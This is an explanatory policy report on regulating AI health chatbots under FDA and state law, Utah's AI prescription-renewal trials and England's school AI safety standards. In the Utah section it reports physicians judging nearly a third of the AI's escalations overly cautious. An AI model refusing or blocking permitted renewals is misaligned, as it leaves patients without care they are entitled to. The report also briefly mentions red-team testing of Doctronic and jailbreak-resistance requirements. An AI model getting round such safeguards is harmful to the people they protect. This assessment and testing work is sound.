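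A chatbot would have difficulty meeting one of those conditions. A wellness product may not refer to specific diseases, give treatment guidance or prompt specific clinical action, and the FDA applies this to what the product does as well as to its advertising. ChatGPT does all three when a user asks. The passage is mainly about sensors, but it suggests that the wellness policy isn't why ChatGPT goes unreviewed.

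The other document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, covers software for health professionals. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
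- It lets the professional check the reasons for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA used to treat software that recommended a single diagnosis or treatment as a device. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will now ease enforcement for some such software.

Patients don't count as health professionals, so this exemption doesn't cover software for them. As written, the law is therefore stricter about a diagnostic chatbot for patients than about the same chatbot for doctors. But a company can avoid the stricter rules by saying its chatbot is not for diagnosis, even if patients use it that way.

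The law firm Honigman's commentary, *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, argues that the two documents are not wholesale revisions of the FDA's policy. This seems right, since they eased oversight of some wearables and some tools for doctors but left the position of general chatbots largely unchanged.

### How well people decide with a chatbot's help

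Bean and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiment on health advice from general chatbots, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 members of the UK public short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. All three models were released in 2024.

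The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right place to seek care only about 56% of the time, and people using them did so less than 45% of the time. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care, and they were worse at identifying conditions.

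Participants often left out important details and had trouble picking the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered. They were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more or less fully. Newer models might also ask better questions.

Google researchers tested whether a chatbot diagnoses people's real symptoms more accurately when it asks more follow-up questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from around the start of 2025. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions to gather more information, and they were 27.6% more accurate on average. A chatbot's answer counted as correct if its five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting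 from a health professional. These self-reports may contain errors, and a correct diagnosis doesn't tell a patient how soon to get help. Still, the result suggests that changing the product can fix part of the problem Bean and colleagues found.

Hua and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models available in July 2026. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice in their first reply in 9 of 12 runs. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to none. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines straight away. Four cases are too few for reliable percentages, but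 they show that a model told to ask questions first can still fail to ask the right ones.

### Can ChatGPT recognise an emergency?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's product soon after its launch. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers submitted each in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race or whether relatives had played down the symptoms. In 52% of responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also advised 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

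The widely cited 52% figure is based on only 64 responses about two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency in 128 responses. It seems to have performed well on textbook emergencies but poorly when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

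The test also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from early 2026 on the same cases. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses with the original format and in 50% when they answered in their own words. The original format did worse on a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text.

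These results make the 52% figure unreliable as a general error rate, but they don't show that chatbots are safe. All the free-text answers counted as errors recommended same-day care, and many free-text answers told the patient to go to the emergency department only if certain symptoms appeared. A clinician might find that reasonable, but a frightened patient at home could easily read it as permission to wait.

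Later models still make such mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

OpenAI reports far better results. Ashley Alexander, its vice-president of health products, told reporters in July that its latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid unnecessary referrals 99% of the time (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). These figures come from the company's own evaluations, and easier cases could explain some of the difference.

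Outside researchers can't easily settle the matter. They often test a model through OpenAI's interface for programmers, which may give different answers from the public product. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) therefore compared answers to the same 50 patient questions across ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and that interface. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who work in Australia, couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it there.

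### What the states have tried

States license health professionals and protect consumers, so they can act without deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device. Their laws so far deal mostly with therapy, impersonation and suicide.

| Law | What it does | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for support tasks but not to conduct therapy | State licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
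| California: AB 489 | Bars AI products from implying that a licensed clinician is giving the advice | Health licensing boards | In force since January 2026 |
| California: SB 243 | Requires companion chatbots to have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026; annual reports to the state start in July 2027 |
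| New York: AI companion law | Requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to AI | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |

Illinois's law is the strictest of these, but it mainly affects products that companies offer as therapy. It exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, and the supplier of a general chatbot can argue that it doesn't offer therapy. Device law has the same gap. A company that designs an app with psychologists and advertises it as therapy has to stop offering it in Illinois, while people there can still discuss their depression with ChatGPT.

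California's ban on chatbots posing as clinicians prevents a real deception, since users may trust a chatbot more if it calls itself a doctor. But the ban doesn't cover the quality of the advice, so a chatbot can state that it isn't a doctor and then recommend the wrong dose without breaking this law.

The companion laws come closest to regulating products by what they do. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is capable of meeting a user's social needs, so a supplier can't avoid the law just by advertising the chatbot for another purpose. The law may well cover ChatGPT, although it exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service.

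A chatbot's crisis procedure may not work reliably. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a case in which a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal lab results to the same case, the banner appeared in none. California requires companies to publish their procedures, but a regulator would have to run tests like this one to find such a fault.

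These laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Three ways to close the gap

A government could regulate a chatbot based on how people use it, whatever the supplier says it is for. Ramaswamy and colleagues lean this way, arguing that consumer chatbots work as "de facto triage tools" despite their disclaimers and may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. The FDA could perhaps start doing this without a new law, under its regulation on intended use.

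But OpenAI might respond by blocking health questions, and people without a doctor would lose free advice. Alexander stresses that many people can't get good care in time. An uninsured person who loses access to a chatbot will probably turn to a search engine instead. In the Bean study that would have done little harm, since the control group did at least as well as the chatbot users. But the study used models from 2024, and if chatbots learn to question patients properly, blocking them will do more harm.

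A narrower rule would reduce this problem. When a product has several functions, the FDA can review only the medical ones. For instance, it could review a chatbot's advice on how urgent symptoms are, but not its explanations of medical terms. OpenAI's recent changes make this division harder. More than 70% of early ChatGPT Health users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space, so in July the company let ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission.

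Regulating by number of users would avoid arguments about purpose. The EU already does this for online platforms, which take on extra duties under the Digital Services Act when they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. The case for a similar rule for chatbots is that even rare errors affect many people when a product has many users. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users received dangerous advice, that would be 30,000 people each week. The rule could require large suppliers to report serious incidents and let independent researchers test the product the public uses.

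A user threshold would regulate products by how many people they reach, even though a product's reach doesn't show how dangerous it is. The threshold would exempt a small app that coaches people through stopping their antidepressants, and it would impose health duties on a large chatbot partly because millions of people ask it about recipes. It would probably work better as an addition to device law than as a replacement.

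Consumer law already bans unfair and deceptive business practices, whether or not a product is a medical device. A regulator could, for example, ask OpenAI for the evidence behind its 99% figures without restricting anyone's access to ChatGPT. But regulators usually enforce consumer law after people have been harmed, and a company that warns of mistakes is harder to accuse of deception.

Regulators could require better warnings, but these may not help people much. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a fuller explanation of the risks of using chatbots for health. The fuller explanation reduced trust by nearly half a standard deviation, a moderate amount, but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment didn't measure whether people made better decisions, so it is unclear whether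 the loss of trust was useful.

A lawsuit in California will test some of these ideas. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026. According to *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, Winters says that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He says he delayed treatment for about six weeks before a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs) almost killed him. He accuses the company of unfair competition and of practising medicine without a licence. He is seeking damages and wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until an independent audit finds it safe.

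OpenAI denies the claims and says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. It also argues that blaming a chatbot for all of someone's medical decisions oversimplifies them. Winters will have to show that the answers caused the delay, which is difficult when a patient could have called a doctor at any time. Even if he wins, the case will concern a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

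## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in renewing patients' prescriptions. It did this through a contract with a company called Doctronic, without changing its medical licensing law. The state promised not to enforce certain rules for 12 months if Doctronic kept to agreed safeguards and reported what happened.

### How Utah suspends a rule

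The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) gives this power to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce. The agency that regulates the company's field must also sign each agreement, which for medicine means the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement must list the rules the state will relax, and all other laws still apply. It must also set out the limits on use, the safeguards, what the company must tell users and what it must report.

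To qualify, a company has to show that it has the necessary skills and money, that the possible benefits to consumers outweigh the risks, and that the trial is suitably small. It also gives the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy a working version of the product to test and attack, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. The legislature or the agency that made the rule decides whether to change it permanently.

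Utah is testing AI prescribing in a regulatory sandbox, and the case for this method is fairly strong. Without a sandbox, officials have to allow or forbid a product before anyone knows how it performs with real patients. With one, they can watch it on a small scale, and the permission expires unless somebody renews it. But the company on trial usually supplies most of the data, and officials who have announced a pioneering programme may not want to end it. Utah's office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. The trial is supposed to find out whether safe AI can help patients keep taking their medicines, so it is odd that the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), says the effort "aims to demonstrate" that it can.

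Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have regulatory sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The firm describes a bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI developers get waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years.

### What Doctronic may renew

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its contract with the state, which kept the title of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) even after all the parties had signed it in October 2025, describes a renewal step by step:

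1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks the patient about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue lab tests.
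4. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case, meaning that it hands the decision to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals patients must see a clinician in person or by video.

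The original list had 192 entries. Many were familiar long-term medicines, such as amlodipine for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and several contraceptive pills. It left out controlled substances (drugs, such as opioids, that the law restricts because they can be abused) and injectables, including insulin. But it included some drugs that can do serious harm, among them the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide.

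In return, the Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which assures the public that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

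Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends on the FDA's discretion, much as general health chatbots do.

### From full review to spot checks

The contract has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third phase, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and there is a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

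Doctronic must report each month how many requests the system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, what users complained about, and any patient harm the company learns of. The harm reports may miss cases, because a patient who has a bad reaction will probably go to a hospital or a regular doctor, and neither has any particular reason to tell Doctronic.

The office can impose extra safeguards or cancel the whole agreement, and its director can amend the safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The office has already changed some of the terms. According to its FAQ, the threshold for moving from the first phase to the second was originally 250 prescriptions in total, and it is now 250 in each group of medicines. The office has also removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

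The contract specifies what Doctronic must measure but not how well it must do. For example, "physician concordance rate" is a benchmark with no required percentage. Once the trial reaches 250, the office must still approve moving it forward, but the contract doesn't state what result would lead the office to refuse.

### What the 91% and 97% figures measure

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures from the state's data sheet. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

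The 97% figure comes from the same cases. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So the second physician agreed with the AI's recommendation in about two-thirds of these second reviews.

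The 91% figure is the more informative of the two, because only the verdicts against the AI seem to have gone to a second physician. If second physicians had also reviewed the cases where the first agreed with the AI, some would presumably have objected, and both physicians would have agreed with the AI in fewer than 91% of cases. The same problem affects a claim in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To test that claim properly, two physicians would have to judge the same random sample without seeing each other's answers.

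Neither figure is an error rate. A physician who asks for a lab result may be preventing a serious mistake or just being careful. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't find out about it, a physician could easily approve the same bad renewal.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. They had professional duties, but their employer needed good results to reach the next phase. The state has started an independent evaluation but doesn't appear to have published any findings. State officials say an earlier analysis helped them decide to go ahead. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the AI's treatment plans in that analysis matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but these data also came from the company, and deciding how to treat a new illness is quite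 different from deciding whether a blood pressure drug still suits someone.

*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months after the trial's launch, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk of each disagreement between its system and its physicians, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

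Outside security testers deliberately tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. This is a reasonable answer for accidental misuse, but the important protections against deliberate misuse are those that don't depend on the user's conversation with the system, such as the fixed drug list and the pharmacist.

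### What 250 cases can show

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero, because a rare error may not have occurred in that sample.

If each renewal has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For 250 renewals, solving (1 − *p*)^250 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation.

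| Reviewed cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (Doctronic's original first phase) | 1.2%, or about 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 (the first two phases together) | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that serious errors affect fewer than one renewal in 1,000 would therefore take almost 3,000 cases without a serious error, about 12 times as many as the original gate required. If the physicians found one such error, the number would rise to more than 4,700.

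Doctronic's true rate of serious errors could be far below 1.2%, but 250 cases are too few to show that. If the system made a serious error in one renewal out of 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in the first 250, and a 29% chance of finding none in the first 1,250. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would contain about 100 serious errors. Some would harm nobody, but one might be renewing a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer.

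The calculation also generously assumes that the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper bound for 250 clean cases doubles to about 2.4%. Another generous assumption is that the cases are independent. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back for a second or third prescription. If the system misunderstands one patient's kidney disease, it may get all three wrong, so the state can learn less from 250 prescriptions than it would from 250 patients.

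The system also has to stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, said that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have found it overcautious, but the office wrote in its data sheet that "we aren't rushing to see that happen." A looser version would approve cases that the tested version escalated, which are probably harder. The old results would be weak evidence about those cases, so the count should arguably restart after such a change.

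Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines is a clear improvement. The contract's drug list has nine classes, so if the state uses the same groups, the new requirement totals 2,250 prescriptions. Safe results for allergy tablets can no longer qualify blood thinners for the next phase. But the bound for each group alone is still 1.2%, and a rarely used drug could advance with its group after few or no prescriptions.

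None of this shows that the AI is more dangerous than a doctor. Doctors also make mistakes when they renew prescriptions, so the AI should be compared with them. But the contract doesn't provide for a comparison group of ordinary renewals, so even after thousands of cases it will be hard to tell from the trial whether the AI is more dangerous.

### The medical board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April calling for the immediate suspension of the programme. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to check the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

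State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI has to cover the clinical questions the board had listed, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The officials also reminded the board that its role is advisory and complained that the 11 signatories had acted outside a public meeting.

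The state's strongest point was that a physician still had to approve each renewal, which made an emergency halt hard to justify in April. But that point covers only the first phase, and the trial's purpose is to move beyond it. The American College of Physicians focused on the later phases and objected to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It added that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition.

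The board got some of what it wanted. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals before approval, and the office has promised that outside evaluators will also vet the proposals.

### Renewing without the patient's record

Critics also objected that Doctronic's system doesn't need to see the patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug in March, but it may not show that a doctor told the patient to stop taking it in April or that a blood test in May found failing kidneys.

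In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options: requiring either the record or a free video visit before any AI renewal, recommending both but letting patients decline, or changing nothing. It chose the second and required Doctronic to document why patients decline.

Its main argument was that ordinary care often doesn't meet the stricter standard. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's records. A strict rule would also exclude some of the patients the trial is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

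The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks, because an emergency refill covers a short gap. The office conceded that past records matter most in long-term illness, and that a text conversation lacks the examination or personal contact that can partly make up for a missing record.

It also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine lab monitoring. But the list includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and the memo's own examples of useful lab results are kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests. A safer compromise would let patients decline for allergy tablets but require recent lab results for drugs like these.

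The office did propose something similar for a few riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, planned operations and new painkillers, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and a physician would have to see the patient at around day 90.

### Who pays for a mistake

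The same memo showed that Doctronic's terms of service stated the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the first clause and exempting AI renewals from the cap. Its FAQ now states that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

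Insurance helps only if an injured patient can show who was at fault. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one has brought them the question.

### Psychiatric drugs and first prescriptions for acne

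Utah started more trials before it had Doctronic's results. By early April 2026 it had signed an agreement with Legion Health to renew psychiatric drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Doctronic's list already included several antidepressants, but Legion's system handles only psychiatric medicines. It can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

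In October, the state went further and approved the first trial in which an AI can start a treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health will offer acne prescriptions from $4.99 a month. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a much stronger acne drug that can cause birth defects, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

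The state's documents list different conditions for each of the three companies. Legion's conditions are on a Utah Department of Commerce page, and Nolla's are in the office's FAQ.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe a first treatment |
| Review before the pharmacy gets the order | One physician, originally for 250 patients | One physician, for 250 requests | Two independent physicians |
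| Condition for moving on | 250 prescriptions per drug group and the office's approval | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
| Next stage | Review of every renewal afterwards, for 1,000 patients | Review of 1,000 requests afterwards, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly review afterwards |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% each month |

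Doctronic's early results, 91% on the strict count and 97% on the lenient one, would both fall short of Legion's 98% standard. Only the lenient result would meet Nolla's 95% standard. These comparisons are rough because the companies' agreements with the state may differ on what counts as agreement. Two physicians review each acne case, so Nolla's progress could depend on how the state counts cases where they disagree.

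A percentage alone also gives every disagreement the same weight. Legion can have four disagreements in its first 250 requests and still pass, whether they concern a missing blood pressure reading or a patient in a manic episode. Nolla's extra condition is better in this respect, because one missed hard stop, such as a prescription for a pregnant patient, keeps the trial from advancing.

Starting a treatment is harder than renewing one because the AI also has to make the diagnosis. But a wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. So approving Nolla before the refill trials have finished isn't obviously reckless, although those trials could have shown first whether the state's monitoring catches mistakes.

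### Is there a rule for expansion?

The programme is growing quickly. Besides these three companies, August AI has an agreement for refills and Expect Fitness has one for physical therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

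Utah has rules for moving a trial from one phase to the next, but it doesn't appear to have a published rule about what one trial must show before the state approves a riskier one. The office scores each proposal against a rubric, sends it to outside clinicians and the medical board's working group, and needs the licensing division's agreement. In general, the office is less willing to test a product when the possible harm is worse and harder to undo. This principle is sensible, but two officials could apply it to the same proposal and reach different decisions.

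Mello has warned about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add diabetes medicines and GLP-1 drugs, which include popular weight-loss injections, once its system is "proven safe and effective". Utah could define that standard by deciding in advance the highest serious error rate it would accept for each group of drugs, how many independently reviewed cases would be needed to rule out a higher rate, and which changes to the system would mean starting the count again. For allergy tablets, 250 cases might be plenty, but a limit of one serious error in 1,000 for blood thinners would take about 3,000 cases, which could be more than a small state's trial can collect in a year.

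Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026. The contract lets the company ask for an extension but doesn't set any result it must achieve to get one.

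## England's safety standards for AI in schools

England's Department for Education has set standards for what a safe generative AI product should do, but it leaves it to suppliers to follow them. No regulator approves software before schools buy it. The department published the first version of the standards in January 2025 and a much more detailed one in January 2026. In November 2026 it proposed a certification scheme that could eventually become compulsory.

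### From expectations to certification

The first version of the standards, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), set out "product safety expectations" under seven headings. The department had worked on them with companies such as Google and Microsoft, according to its *Education secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. The expectations described outcomes and let suppliers choose how to achieve them. For instance, a supplier could build a filter for harmful content into its product or rely on a separate one.

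The second version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), calls them "standards" and has 13 headings. Between the two versions, the department interviewed more experts, reviewed research and held discussions with over 1,000 pupils, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides about the standards. The new version is far more prescriptive. Filtering must now be part of the product, and one rule covers whether a chatbot may say "I think".

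Neither version of the standards is law. Chantler-Hicks's *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’* describes the 2026 standards as non-statutory, so a supplier does not break the law merely by ignoring them. Some existing laws overlap with the standards. Data protection law applies to any product that handles pupils' personal data. The Online Safety Act applies to a generative AI service if users can share content with each other or if it searches live websites, but a simple homework helper may do neither.

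The department lists related laws under each of the seven original headings, but none under the four new ones on pupils' development, mental health and manipulation, which depend almost entirely on guidance. By contrast, California and New York legally require crisis procedures for companion chatbots. Binding rules may still come through the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which a UK minister told the House of Commons gives the government powers to regulate currently unregulated chatbots, according to Westminster Brief.

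The consultation of 10 November 2026 covers education technology in general, including products without AI. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department for Education would run the certification scheme itself and might legally require suppliers to take part if too few join. The proposal followed a report in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found recurring gaps in compliance. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) lists AI tutors, platforms for pupils with special educational needs and schools' record-management systems among the products covered. Suppliers would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

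The consultation doesn't change anybody's legal duties. If the scheme goes ahead, a school could look for a certificate instead of relying on the supplier's word. Suppliers wouldn't have to take part unless the government later made the scheme compulsory.

### The standards by heading

Nine of the 13 headings deal with matters that a school might expect to find in any software contract, with some additions for AI.

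| Heading | What the department expects | In the 2025 version? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The supplier says what the product is for and which pupils it suits, and has evidence for its claims | No |
| Educational use cases | The supplier picks the product's uses from a list, such as marking or personal tutoring | No |
| Filtering | The product blocks harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images and other languages | Yes |
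| Monitoring and reporting | The product logs prompts and responses, and alerts staff to harmful content and possible child protection concerns | Yes |
| Security | The product resists jailbreaking (attempts to talk it out of its restrictions), and the supplier tests new versions before release | Yes |
| Privacy and data protection | The supplier explains its use of data in language children understand, and has a lawful basis for any commercial use | Yes |
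| Intellectual property | The supplier doesn't train models on pupils' or teachers' work without permission | Yes |
| Design and testing | The supplier tests the product with a realistic range of users, including children | Yes |
| Governance | The supplier assesses risks and has a formal complaints procedure | Yes |

The use cases help decide which standards apply, much as intended use does for a medical device. The department names three uses to which the cognitive development standards apply, including personal tutors. Research and writing aids aren't among them, although essays are an obvious task for pupils to hand over to AI. But the department says its list isn't complete, so a supplier couldn't safely avoid these standards by calling its tutor a writing aid.

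### What the new standards ask of a product

The cognitive development standards are meant to stop pupils from handing their thinking over to the product, which the department calls cognitive offloading. By default, the product shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with a hint, ask the pupil to try a first step or explain what they understand, and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching from coaching to a mode that gives full answers more easily should involve some friction or require a teacher's approval. The product also has to detect offloading, such as pasting text into an answer box, and report how often it happens.

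Bridget Phillipson, who launched the standards as education secretary, said AI must "encourage, not spoon feed". That is sensible for practice questions. The rule that AI should not give complete worked examples by default is more debatable, because teachers often show beginners how to solve one problem before asking them to try another. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material. Trials of AI and learning are relevant to how much these rules matter, and the department says it may change the list as evidence arrives.

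Under the standards for emotional and social development, a product shouldn't seem like a person. It should avoid "I" statements and human-like names and avatars, except in a short role-play such as practising French in an imagined café. It shouldn't ask about personal or emotional matters or try to build a relationship with the pupil. It needs a time limit that pupils can't get around and that only a teacher or administrator can reset. Teachers receive reports on how long each pupil uses the product and how personal the conversations become, but they don't see the content.

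The mental health standards require the product to detect signs of distress, including mentions of suicide or self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", sudden increases in requests for help, and spikes in use at night. Depending on the signs, the product either points the pupil to suitable support or alerts the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. It always directs the pupil to human help. The supplier must involve child mental health experts and publish a crisis procedure.

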